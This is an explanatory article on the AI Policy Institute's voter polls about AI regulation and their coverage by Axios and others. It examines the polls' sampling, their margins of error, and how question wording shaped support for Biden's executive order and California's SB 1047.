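# Axios exclusives on the AI Policy Institute's voter polls, 2023 to 2025

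## The AI Policy Institute and how its polls are made

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is an American think tank that polls voters about artificial intelligence and campaigns for its regulation. Daniel Colson, an entrepreneur, founded it in 2023. AIPI gives many of its polls to a single news outlet before releasing them. It began with the news site Axios, which ran exclusives on AIPI polls on August 9 and September 21, 2023. TIME and Politico ran later ones. The polls mostly found large majorities in favour of caution, and people used them as evidence in the debates over President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on safety duties for developers of the largest AI models. Critics said the wording of the questions steered respondents to their answers.

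### Aims and money

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) wrote in its August 2023 launch release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, that the field had no organization to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and that AIPI would fill that role. It meant to channel how Americans feel about AI and to "pressure lawmakers to take action". It reasoned that politicians have an incentive to back a slowdown because most voters want one, but that someone has to show them the polling because AI ranks low among the issues voters care about. AIPI also expected its polling to establish it with lawmakers as an expert on the subject. It chose to focus on catastrophe and human extinction and to leave the threat to jobs largely to others.

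A year later, AIPI still printed the same mission text under its releases. By late 2026, it described itself on its website as an independent research organization, and Colson ran a separate non-profit, the AI Policy Network, for advocacy and lobbying.

Much of AIPI's documented funding comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who now pays for work on risks from AI. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where a group of evaluators recommends grants. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $142,000 for AIPI, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,635,000, the second-largest sum in that year's table. In 2026, AIPI reported on Manifund, a website where charities look for donors, that it had raised about $2.3 million over the previous twelve months from SFF and individuals. It had spent $1.12 million in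 2025 and wanted $3.87 million for 2026, about a quarter of it for polling, research and events. These sources do not show who paid for the polls of summer 2023, a year before the earliest of these grants.

### What an exclusive gives each side

According to Mediabistro, an exclusive lets one outlet run a story first. Under an embargo, journalists receive material early and agree not to publish it until a set time.

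An exclusive gives the outlet news that its rivals lack, and reporters value that. Talking Biz News cites a 2023 survey by the media-software firm Muck Rack in which 76% of reporters said they were more likely to cover a story if they had it exclusively. The source can also get more prominent coverage. According to PR News' *How to Harness the Power of the Exclusive Story*, an item that would otherwise be a blurb in the business section might make the front page if the newspaper knows no one else has it, and other outlets then tend to follow. Publicists also count on some influence over how the story is told. *The Rules of PR Exclusives*, a guide by the PR agency Carve Comms, promises more say over tone and message, though an agency has its own reasons to promise that. However, PR News warns publicists that they do not have final control over the timing and that the story may run less prominently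 than they expected.

Sources sometimes attach conditions to an exclusive. The Columbia Journalism Review criticised The New York Times for accepting early access to a Columbia University report on terms that restricted whom it could ask for comment. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), the August 9 story, shows no sign of such terms. AIPI's influence on it was more ordinary. AIPI supplied the numbers and chose the outlet, and the sentence that Colson "told Axios" also appears word for word in AIPI's press release. Axios added material of its own, including a KPMG study on how far people trust governments to regulate AI, and told readers in the last line that AIPI favours a cautious approach.

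### Who answers the questions

YouGov, an international polling company, ran AIPI's polls in the summer of 2023, surveying 1,001 voters from July 18 to 21 for the launch and 1,118 from September 2 to 6 for a second poll (AI Policy Institute, 2023). By late October AIPI, an advocacy group, was doing the fieldwork itself. It polled Californians over web panels with Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns on AI (AI Policy Institute, *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*, 2023). For its poll on Biden's executive order, it found respondents through Lucid, a marketplace that sells access to many survey panels (AI Policy Institute, *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations Support President Biden's*).

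Either way, the respondents came from opt-in panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys online, usually for small payments. For a probability panel, the pollster draws names or addresses at random from the population and invites those people to join. Pew Research Center (2023) tested both kinds against 28 benchmarks, largely government statistics, and found that opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average and probability panels by 2.6.

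Some of that error comes from people who do not answer seriously. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes a poll by YouGov and The Economist in which one in five young Americans appeared to believe the Holocaust was a myth. The result made international news but was almost certainly wrong, because such "bogus respondents" are a common problem in opt-in polls.

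The change from YouGov to a marketplace may have made the data worse. The pollster Gary Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, cites a comparison by Gordon and colleagues in which firms' own panels gave better data than marketplaces on nearly every measure. He also complains that the big marketplaces list hundreds of panels without saying how they are recruited or managed. But YouGov's data has had problems too. Langer recounts that the firm had to apologise for a 2024 survey on churchgoing, after finding that it had not properly applied its fraud checks and that fake respondents had shifted the main result by a few points.

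Pollsters use weighting to try to correct an unrepresentative sample. If half the respondents have a degree but only 40% of the electorate does, the pollster counts each graduate as 0.8 of a person and everyone else as 1.2 to match the electorate. EMARKETER's *Are US Voters Excited or Concerned About the Growth of AI?* (2023) reports that YouGov weighted AIPI's first poll by gender, age, race, education and region. In its own polls, AIPI weighted to the 2020 electorate or a projected 2024 electorate. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI SB1047 California Poll Topline* (2024) lists the weighting variables as education, gender, race, 2020 vote and "survey engagement", presumably a measure of how much people take part in surveys. Weighting corrects only for the traits it uses, so if people who join survey panels worry more about technology than other people of the same age, education and politics,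 weighting by those traits won't remove the difference.

### What the margin of error covers

The margin of error is the range within which chance in sampling alone would keep a result 95 times in 100. For a simple random sample of n people, and a result near 50%, where chance has most room, it is

1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n) = 0.98 ÷ √n.

For 1,001 people that makes 3.1 points. AIPI reported 3.3 for its first poll.

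Weighting explains gaps of this kind. When some respondents count for more than others, a few people can swing the result, so the sample behaves like a smaller one. YouGov corrects for this by multiplying the margin of error by √(1 + CV²), where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), a YouGov poll on SB 1047 for that advocacy group, includes all the figures needed for the calculation. With 1,136 respondents, the margin before weighting is 2.9 points. The weights had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.37, so the correction factor is √1.137, or about 1.07, and the weighted margin is 3.1 points.

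The size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise can also be calculated from a reported margin, by dividing 0.98 by the margin and squaring the result. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll* reported a margin of 4.9 points for 1,000 Californians in August 2024, which is equivalent to a simple random sample of 400 (0.98 / 0.049 = 20, and 20² = 400). The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported 3.5 points for 1,018 likely voters in September.

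| Poll | Respondents from | Number | Reported margin | Margin if a random sample | Equally precise random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | YouGov | 1,001 | 3.3 | 3.1 | about 880 |
| AI Policy Institute, September 2023 | YouGov | 1,118 | 3.2 | 2.9 | about 940 |
| AI Policy Institute, October 2023, California | web panels | 1,105 | 4.4 | 2.9 | about 500 |
| AI Policy Institute, 2023, executive order | Lucid | 1,132 | 3.8 | 2.9 | about 670 |
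| AI Policy Institute, July 2024, California | web panels | 1,000 | 5.2 | 3.1 | about 360 |
| AI Policy Institute, August 2024, California | online | 1,000 | 4.9 | 3.1 | about 400 |
| AI Policy Institute, September 2024, California | web panels | 1,018 | 3.5 | 3.1 | about 780 |
| Economic Security Project Action, September 2024 | YouGov | 1,136 | 3.1 | 2.9 | about 1,000 |

The margins were probably wide because AIPI's own samples were less representative of the electorate than YouGov's and needed heavier weights. It is unclear why the margin then fell so far between August and September 2024. AIPI may have had a better sample, or it may have calculated the margin differently.

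Results for a single party are much less precise. If Republicans make up a quarter of a sample with an effective size of 400 people, their effective sample size is 100, and the margin of error is nearly 10 points.

The margin of error covers only chance, which is probably the smaller problem. A margin of 3.1 points implies an average error of about 1.3 points from chance, far less than the 5.8 points that Pew measured for opt-in samples. In a note to the Economic Security Project Action poll, YouGov warns that the margin leaves out bias in who joins the panel. In a passage that Langer quotes, the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, calls a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "misleading". An error of six points matters for narrow leads and for comparisons between polls, but it does not overturn a result like the one in AIPI's first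 poll, where 72% preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up.

### How a question moves its answer

Question wording can distort a poll's results more than sampling can, and the margin of error does not account for it. A question may give one side's arguments or both, and may put either side first. AIPI's July 2024 poll on SB 1047 presented the case for the bill before the case against, and its September poll reversed the order. What respondents read earlier in the survey can also affect their answers.

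YouGov tested some effects of question wording in April 2023, three months before AIPI's first poll. More than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing certain large AI systems. On April 3, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults whether they supported such a pause, in a question that mentioned the signatories and their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 69% said they did. After complaints that the question was one-sided, YouGov surveyed another 1,000 people from April 7 to 11 and randomly gave each person one of three versions. When the question included no arguments, 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed it. (Some later summaries give 58% and 23%.) With the original wording, 61% supported it and 19% opposed it. When the question also included the critics' reply, that the letter overstated the risks and threatened useful research,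 60% supported it and 20% opposed it.

YouGov concluded that wording had little effect, at least among the versions it tried. That is fair, but the test could easily have missed an effect of five points. Each version went to about 333 people, so each result has a margin of error of at least 5.4 points, and the difference between two results has a margin of about 7.6. Results changed more between the two surveys, with the same wording drawing 69% in the first and 61% in the second, about a week later. The second survey came after the first rush of news about the letter, covered adult citizens instead of all adults, and asked different questions beforehand. Nobody can say how much each of these differences contributed.

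The same two surveys gave mixed evidence on whether context affects responses. YouGov moved the pause question, which mentions profound risks, to after a question about AI ending the human race, and the share at least somewhat concerned about that outcome stayed at 46%. But only 43% were at least somewhat concerned about human extinction in general, while 66% were at least somewhat concerned about extinction through nuclear weapons. Logically, the general concern should be at least as common as any specific one. Naming a danger seems to make people more likely to say they fear it, which is relevant to any poll that asks about AI catastrophes one after another.

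The answer options also affect a poll's results. The Economic Security Project Action poll first described SB 1047 and let people say "not sure". It found 78% in support, 12% opposed and 10% unsure. It then asked the same people whether Governor Gavin Newsom should sign the bill or reject it, with no third option, and got 80% to 20%. Opposition rose by eight points and support by two, so a forced choice does not always favor the side that commissioned the poll. A middle option can have a larger effect. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a survey of surveys, lists an AIPI question in which 82% chose going "slowly and deliberately" and 8% chose speeding up. When the polling firm Public First also offered continuing at about the same pace, 39% chose that, 33% chose slowing down and 11% chose acceleration.

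Support also varied with the strength of the proposal. In the 2023 AIPI polls that AI Impacts collected, 62% agreed that it would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", and 49% supported a legally enforced pause on advanced research. Support for the pause, the firmest proposal, was 33 points below the 82% for the mildest, going slowly and deliberately. That gap is several times the largest difference in YouGov's test of framings.

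## The Axios exclusives and the executive order poll, August to November 2023

### The August 9 story

Axios ran AIPI's first poll under the headline "Americans distrust AI giants". Of the 1,001 voters in the July survey, 82% did not trust tech executives to regulate AI, while 56% supported a federal agency to regulate it and 14% opposed one. Axios also reported that 72% preferred to slow AI development, 8% preferred to speed it up, and 86% believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. It presented the results as newsworthy because the two parties' voters agree on little and strong support for new federal regulation is rare.

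Several of these figures summarize a longer set of answers. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list the research group updated until January 2024, gives the wording of many questions and the share of respondents who chose each answer.

| What Axios reported | Question or statement | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 82% don't trust tech executives | Whether tech executives "can't be trusted to self-regulate" | Agree 82%, disagree 13% |
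| 56% for a federal agency, 14% against | A federal agency regulating the use of AI | Support 56%, oppose 14% |
| 86% believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe | How likely it is that AI "could accidentally cause a catastrophic event" | Extremely likely 28%, very 25%, somewhat 33%, not at all 7% |
| Three in four in both parties see a possible threat to human existence | Concern about a threat to "the existence of the human race" | Extremely concerned 24%, very 19%, somewhat 33%, not at all 18% |
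| 62% concerned, 21% excited | Feelings about AI | Concerned 62%, excited 21%, neutral 16% |

The AI Policy Institute's release gave two figures for the catastrophe question: 83% in the headline and 86% in the list of findings below it. Axios used 86%, which was right because the three answers that count as belief add up to that number. Rounding could change the sum by at most 1.5 points, too little to explain the 83%. The 83% is probably a mistake, though the institute still had it on its homepage in November 2026.

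The way AIPI counted belief matters more than those three points. The 86% included everyone who chose any answer above "not at all likely", the lowest on the scale. Only 53% thought an accidental catastrophe was extremely or very likely. AIPI similarly combined the 43% who were extremely or very concerned about a threat to human existence with the 33% who were "somewhat" concerned, and reported that 76% believed in the threat.

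The 72% and the 8% seem to come from different questions. On one, 82% chose going "slowly and deliberately" and 8% chose speeding up. On the other, 72% wanted to slow down "development and deployment" and 12% wanted to speed up both. AIPI's release paired the 72% with the 8%, and Axios did the same. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development* gave 82% and 8%, as AIPI's homepage later did. The mix-up makes little difference, since large majorities chose the slower option on both questions.

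### What Axios added, and who repeated the figures

Alongside the poll, Axios cited a KPMG study in which 71% of people across 17 countries thought AI regulation was necessary, and a survey in which 62% of British adults wanted laws on AI. It also cautioned that only 49% of Americans in the KPMG study had confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 86% in China and 70% in India, and that Americans still held net positive views of technology, according to an annual trust survey by the PR firm Edelman.

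AIPI had never polled before, so its poll could not show a decline in trust, although Axios called it an example of "slowly eroding trust in tech companies". The low level of trust is well supported, however. In a June 2023 Ipsos poll that AI Impacts lists, 83% did not trust the companies developing AI to do so responsibly, almost the same as AIPI's 82%. The Ipsos poll also found that 72% did not trust the federal government to regulate AI, so many people evidently want a regulator they would not trust very much.

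Axios had only a short head start, because AIPI released the poll the same Wednesday. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* covered it, quoting AIPI's press release. The Hill described AIPI as a think tank that measures public opinion and offers policy expertise, and the Washington Examiner called it an "AI-focused think tank". Neither mentioned, as Axios had, that AIPI campaigns for caution. A day later, an iHeart radio station repeated the figures but credited them only to YouGov. ZDNet also covered the poll, and on August 23 the International Association of Privacy Professionals relayed ZDNet's account of the figures, including the 86%.

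AIPI released a second set of results from the survey on August 11. It reported that 64% of respondents supported a package of licences, safety evaluations and independent audits for advanced models, while 13% opposed it. Requiring developers to demonstrate safety before release had 65% support and 11% opposition.

### How other polls compare

Pollsters asked about a federal AI agency at least seven times in 2023, so AIPI's result on this question is the easiest of its results to check. Most of the figures below come from AI Impacts. The last row comes from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023), a survey of 1,006 adults by a university policy centre. Three of the pollsters compared the agency to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines.

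| Poll, 2023 | How the pollster described the agency | For | Against | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University, January | Like the FDA | 55% | 41% | 4% |
| Public First, March | Like the FDA, for new AI models | 50% | 23% | 27% |
| Data for Progress, March and September | After a neutral description | 62% | 27% | 11% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Like the FDA | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| AI Policy Institute, July | Regulating the use of AI | 56% | 14% | 30% |
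| Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, September | Regulating the use of AI | 62% | 38% | 0% |

Support in AIPI's poll was typical or slightly low compared with the other polls. Opposition was the lowest of all, mainly because many respondents were unsure (30%, according to The Hill). Vanderbilt's questionnaire listed only "support" and "oppose". If the same people had answered both polls, 6 points of AIPI's unsure group would have moved to support and 24 to opposition, reducing the lead from four to one to about 1.6 to one. This comparison is rough because the samples differed, but it suggests that most of the undecided did not lean towards support. AIPI also reported a two-to-one lead among Republicans, while Republicans in Vanderbilt's survey split 54% to 46%.

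A middle option had a similar effect on questions about pace. The Sentience Institute, a non-profit that studies attitudes to AI and animals, included one in its 2023 AIMS survey, where 49% called AI development too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, only 2.5% called it too slow and 19% were not sure. The 49% is well short of AIPI's 72%, but opinion has since moved in AIPI's direction. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on June 1, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, 22% chose "about the right pace" and 1% said too slowly. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported a larger majority in the outlet's own poll with Harris, which had no middle option. In that poll, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, and 23% wanted speed even if it led to mistakes.

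AIPI's question about feelings also made respondents choose concern, excitement, or something in between, though people can feel both. Excitement was the choice of 21%. A few days after the exclusive, Axios and the pollster Morning Consult asked about enthusiasm and concern separately. According to AI Impacts, 66% were very or somewhat concerned, close to AIPI's 62%, but 41% were very or somewhat enthusiastic, so some respondents must have been both.

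One commenter in an online discussion of the poll felt that many of its long, multi-paragraph questions somewhat favoured caution, but that plenty of the short ones did not. Another replied that many polls had found the same thing. Answers to the short questions leaned the same way as answers to the long ones, with 62% agreeing and 26% disagreeing that stopping or significantly slowing AI progress would be good. But several of the short questions were agree-or-disagree statements in favour of caution, and some respondents tend to agree with any statement a pollster gives them. In the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development when the question was about support, and 37% opposed it when the question was about opposition. These shares add up to 108%, so the form of the question probably created at least eight points of agreement. That effect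 is much too small to explain AIPI's 36-point lead for slowing or stopping AI.

Three polls from the summer of 2023 allow a better comparison because they used the same wording. AIPI, Rethink Priorities and YouGov each asked about the Center for AI Safety's statement, which calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In AIPI's poll, 70% agreed and 11% disagreed. Rethink Priorities got 59% and 26%, and YouGov got 55% and 18% in a poll of its own six weeks before it did AIPI's fieldwork. A majority agreed in all three polls, but agreement was 11 to 15 points higher in AIPI's. One possible reason is that AIPI polled only voters, who may have firmer opinions than other adults. Its respondents may also have seen the statement after a series of questions about dangers.

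### The September 21 report card

The second exclusive drew on YouGov's September poll of 1,118 voters for AIPI. AIPI had already published results from the poll on September 13 and 19, but Axios had first access to a "report card" in which AIPI judged nine federal proposals on AI against the poll. Axios' *How AI policy aligns with what voters want* printed none of the poll's percentages. It mentioned three of AIPI's criteria and relayed AIPI's complaint that current proposals dealt with immediate harms more than with long-term threats to human existence. Its quotation from Colson closely matches one in AIPI's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, released two days earlier.

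Axios later updated the story "with additional detail about AIPI", according to an editor's note that does not specify the detail. The addition was probably the sentence explaining that AIPI advocates "political solutions to potential catastrophic risks". Readers needed that information to judge the report card.

AI Policy Institute's *AI Policies Under the Microscope* sets out seven criteria for a good policy, with a poll result in support of each.

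| Criterion | What voters favoured | For and against |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts to advances in AI | Preparing for more powerful models, over rules for today's models only | 67% to 13% |
| Discourages risky deployment | Making powerful AI harder to release | 66% to 14% |
| Reduces proliferation | Keeping AI from bad actors, over giving everyone its benefits | 65% to 22% |
| Affects training | Regulating models at their creation, not just their use | 65% to 12% |
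| Restricts capabilities | Explicit limits on how powerful models can become | 67% to 14% |
| Addresses current dangers | Regulating today's most advanced models | 66% to 14% |
| Prevents or delays superintelligence | Making this a goal of policy | 63% to 16% |

AIPI approved of the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, which proposed licences and audits for powerful models and would have clarified that AI companies could be liable for harm. However, AIPI questioned how strong the final legislation would be. It also approved of a bill ordering a study of AI's role in making biological weapons. It was less enthusiastic about bills on biased algorithms and on labelling AI-generated content, which it thought treated AI as an ordinary consumer technology. None of the nine proposals explicitly restricted AI capabilities or superintelligence.

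AIPI chose the report card's seven criteria. Its September poll showed that most voters approved of each one, but voters never ranked them or compared the bills, so Axios was too generous in telling readers that the report card graded proposals by how they lined up with public sentiment. For example, the REAL Political Ads Act would require political advertisements to disclose their use of AI. In the same poll, 77% supported such a law and 10% opposed it, a better result than for any of the seven criteria. A report card based on popularity alone would have put the bill near the top, but AIPI judged that it dealt with one narrow kind of misuse.

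Voters were much less sure about open-source AI. Open-sourcing a model usually means publishing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that others can run it or train it further. In the AI Policy Institute's September 13 release, *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, 47% opposed this for powerful models and 23% supported it. AIPI said in a note that it had simplified the question because most respondents would not know what weights were. That was sensible, but 30% took neither side even after reading brief arguments, so many people had no settled view on the subject.

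The same release reported that 66% wanted AI companies to have a board seat for government regulators, and that 71% believed AI's potential risks were greater than its potential benefits "and that we should err on the side of caution". A person can favor caution without believing that the risks outweigh the benefits. When Rethink Priorities asked in April whether AI would do more good or more harm, 49% said good and 31% said harm, according to AI Impacts. In January, Monmouth had found only 9% expecting more good and 41% expecting more harm. The 71% is better evidence that respondents favored caution than that they believed AI would turn out badly.

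### The poll on Biden's executive order

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Axios' *AI+* (2023), the outlet's November 1 newsletter, said the order's most stringent part was the requirement that developers of the most powerful new models test them and share the results with the government. The rules applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which excluded nearly every AI service then available. The order did not require licences, which were part of a package that 64% of AIPI's respondents had supported in July. Axios also warned that a later president could reverse the order, as President Trump did in January 2025.

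The newsletter did not mention AIPI's poll on the order, and there is no known Axios story about it. AIPI published the results itself, reporting that 69% of 1,132 registered voters supported the order and 15% opposed it. Support was 64% among Republicans and 65% among independents. AIPI's release describes the order as one that "would manage the development of artificial intelligence" but does not quote the poll question. The order was long and only days old, so few people can have read it, and most respondents were probably reacting to whatever AIPI told them about it.

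Some of the other questions were visibly slanted, even in summary. On testing and monitoring large training runs, 71% thought the requirements important and wanted them stronger, while 10% thought they put undue restrictions on companies. The release mentions no answer for people who thought the requirements about right. AIPI did report such an answer on regulation in general, and the result was just as lopsided, with 75% saying the government should do more, 18% that it had done enough and 6% that it had done too much. In YouGov's own August poll, which AI Impacts lists, a similar 78% wanted more regulation of AI, on a five-option scale from "much more" to "much less".

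In November, Ipsos asked about the order's provisions one by one, so its results did not rely on a single description of the whole order. In Ipsos' *There's strong bipartisan support for Biden's executive order on AI*, more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans supported developing standards to test that AI systems are safe, detecting AI-generated content, preventing discrimination in housing and other federal programmes, and working with other countries. The parties divided over federal funding for AI research, which 60% of Democrats but only 43% of Republicans wanted to increase.

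## California's SB 1047 and the dispute over wording, 2024

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models, those costing more than $100 million to train, to write safety plans, test for dangerous abilities and take "reasonable care" to prevent disasters. The state attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules. *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) gives the threshold for a disaster as mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and lists yearly outside audits and whistleblower protections among the bill's other provisions.

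Pollsters asked voters about the bill in at least six polls between July and September 2024. Support ranged from 28% to 78%, depending largely on who wrote the question.

### A forerunner in 2023

State senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had outlined the idea in September 2023 in SB 294, a bill that only stated his intentions. AIPI and Encode Justice, which later co-sponsored SB 1047, polled 1,105 Californians about the proposal in late October and released the results in November. AIPI reported that 74% thought AI companies should have to test and certify powerful models and 7% thought they should not. It also reported that 63% favoured liability for harm and 14% opposed it.

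Given a choice in the same poll, 68% preferred that California lead on AI rules and 32% preferred that it stay friendly to business. In July 2024 AIPI asked a similar question but let people say they were not sure. Support for leading on rules fell to 57%, and 16% wanted to avoid harsh regulation.

AIPI also showed respondents policy goals two at a time and asked which they preferred. Preventing catastrophes such as biological terrorism won 71% of its match-ups, compared with the 50% an average goal would win. AIPI incorrectly reported this as meaning that the goal was "a top priority" for 71% of Californians.

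### AIPI's three summer polls

AIPI first asked about SB 1047 itself on July 9, 2024, and found 59% for the bill, 20% against and 22% unsure. Some of the support was weak, since only 47% wanted their representatives to vote for the bill, while 15% wanted a vote against and 38% did not know, according to AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), which lists every question and result. The survey also found 70% support for holding developers liable for catastrophic harm, but 53% for creating the Frontier Model Division, a new state office to oversee compliance.

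AIPI's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* described the results in more flattering terms. It said support was "even higher" among independents, at 51%, although that is lower than the 59% among voters in general. It left out Republicans' views of the bill, 44% for and 33% against. The headline drew on the finding that tech workers supported the bill by 64% to 17%, but the release does not say how many tech workers answered. Even if they made up a fifth of the sample, the margin of error on their answers would be more than 11 points, so the five-point gap between them and voters in general could easily be due to chance.

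The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the poll on its website on July 23. In *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024), the institute's director, Anthony Aguirre, said the results confirmed that a "disinformation effort" against the bill had had little effect. A single poll can't show that, and AIPI had no earlier poll on the bill to compare it with.

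AIPI's next poll, on August 4 and 5, found 65% for and 25% against. It was aimed at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, which had asked for changes to the bill. The AI Policy Institute reported that voters rejected each change it tested:

- 69% wanted the state to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, and 17% preferred Anthropic's idea of liability only after a catastrophe.
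- 69% wanted broad protection for whistleblowers, including contractors, and 17% wanted it narrower.
- 56% wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division and 16% wanted to remove it.
- 51% opposed letting companies redact their public safety plans and 25% were in favour.

These were real disputes, but few respondents can have known the details behind them. Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, recalled in the discussion with Rozenshtein and colleagues that the original whistleblower rules covered even Anthropic's janitors and OpenAI's cafeteria staff. Respondents could not have learned this from a choice between "broad" and "narrow" protection. The poll also did not keep the provisions it tested in the bill. On August 15, ten days after AIPI found majority support for the Frontier Model Division, Wiener amended the bill to remove the division.

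AIPI found 70% support in late August, up 11 points from July. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who favoured the bill, later wrote that support had risen over time. The rise is larger than chance would usually produce, but voters may not have changed their minds. From July to early August, opposition rose nearly as much as support, so the lead stayed at about 40 points, while the unsure group shrank from 22% to about 10%. Support for individual provisions also jumped, and support for the liability provision rose from 70% to 80% in four weeks. A different mix of respondents, or a change in how AIPI presented the "not sure" option, would explain these changes at least as well as a sudden shift of opinion about a state bill.

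Politico's newsletters carried the July and late August results, and Fast Company carried the early August ones. No Axios story on any of the three polls is known. Wiener also used the polls, saying in his press release on the Assembly vote that polling had "repeatedly shown overwhelming, bipartisan support" and that tech workers were more supportive of the bill than the general public. AIPI's July figures only weakly support the claim about tech workers.

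### The Chamber of Commerce's question

The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned its own poll from Bold Decision. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, reported that 28% supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral. The firm interviewed 1,005 likely voters online from August 9 to 12, within a week of the AIPI poll that found 65% in favour.

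| | AIPI, July | Chamber of Commerce, August |
|---|---|---|
| What the bill does | Makes companies "conduct safety tests" | Creates an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed" |
| Whom it affects | "Companies that develop advanced AI" | "Small startup companies" |
| When they pay | If their models "cause catastrophic harm" and they failed to take "appropriate precautions" | If they don't follow "orders from state bureaucrats"; fines of "tens of millions of dollars" |
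| Supporters' case | Future models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, so California must ensure precautions | None |
| Opponents' case | Supporters are "fear mongering"; the bill would create red tape, push companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest | "Burdensome regulations" could push companies out, taking investment and jobs with them |
| Answers offered | Support, oppose, not sure | Strongly or somewhat support, neutral, somewhat or strongly oppose |
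| Result | 59% for, 20% against | 28% for, 46% against |

Both questions warned that companies might leave California, so that argument alone did not turn people against the bill. The questions differed more in how they described the bill. The Chamber's question listed costs but gave no purpose, and it never mentioned safety tests or catastrophes. Just before it, respondents had read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, a very large number for a state with about 18 million jobs.

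Parts of the description were also wrong. The bill applied to models that cost over $100 million to train and, after the August amendments, to developers who spent more than $10 million adapting one. Most people would not call companies with that much money small startups. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists which developers the bill covered among the points that opponents misrepresented. It is less clear whether the description was wrong about the new agency. The Frontier Model Division was still in the bill when Bold Decision did its interviews, but its job was to oversee compliance with safety rules, and Wiener had removed it by the time the Chamber publicised the poll.

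Rosenblatt's summary added that voters "express great concern" that bills like SB 1047 would hamper innovation and damage the economy. None of the five questions printed in the memo asked whether voters had this concern. The memo attributed to them a concern that appeared in the wording of the question they read.

AIPI's July wording was fairer but not neutral. Hardly anyone objects to liability for a company that failed to take "appropriate precautions" against a catastrophe, and the question left out the Frontier Model Division, the least popular provision in the poll. The question also put the supporters' case first and included a concrete danger in it. The opponents' case began with harm to innovation and then accused supporters of fear mongering, which some respondents may have found off-putting.

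AIPI's early August poll found support for the bill 40 points ahead of opposition, while the Chamber's poll found it 18 points behind. In YouGov's 2023 experiment on pausing AI, different wordings had changed support by only about four points. Everyone in that experiment knew what a pause was, but most voters presumably knew little about SB 1047 beyond what the pollster told them, so changing the description effectively changed the bill they were judging.

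### The push-poll charge

The Chamber's poll appeared just before the legislature's final votes. *Newsom's scaled-back surrogate role* (Gardiner and Korte, 2024), the August 28 edition of Politico's California newsletter, included it along with AIPI's 70% figure. Lovely reported in The American Prospect that the Chamber did not publish the full results at first but added them later that day.

Wiener told Lovely that the Chamber's question was "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and that it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". Denise Davis, speaking for the Chamber, replied that the question came directly from the bill's language and highlighted the financial penalties. Her defence accounts for the question's mention of fines but not of small startups. An unnamed Democratic strategist, whom Lovely described as unaffiliated with the bill, called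 the Chamber's question "really badly biased" and AIPI's "a much fairer question".

Bold Decision's poll was a real survey with a loaded question, not a push poll in the strict sense. Push polls are campaign messages that callers deliver to large numbers of voters under the guise of a survey, and a thousand interviews could not sway an electorate of millions. The Chamber later campaigned with the poll by publicising the answer before the wording.

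Opponents made a similar charge against the polls that favoured the bill. Lovely (2024), in *Californians Want Controls on AI*, an opinion piece in The Guardian, wrote that opponents dismissed those polls as biased because groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or conducted them all, but he named none of these critics. AIPI also mentioned "criticism of past public opinion research" in September without saying whose it was. The critics were right about who paid for the polls. By letting an opponent help with the questions, AIPI could test whether that had distorted the results.

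### The poll that Colson wrote with Dean Ball

Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and wrote a newsletter on AI policy. He thought nobody could yet say what "reasonable care" meant for such new technology, and could not see how advanced open-source models would survive under the bill. He and Colson developed the questions together, and AIPI put them to 1,018 likely California voters on September 13 and 14.

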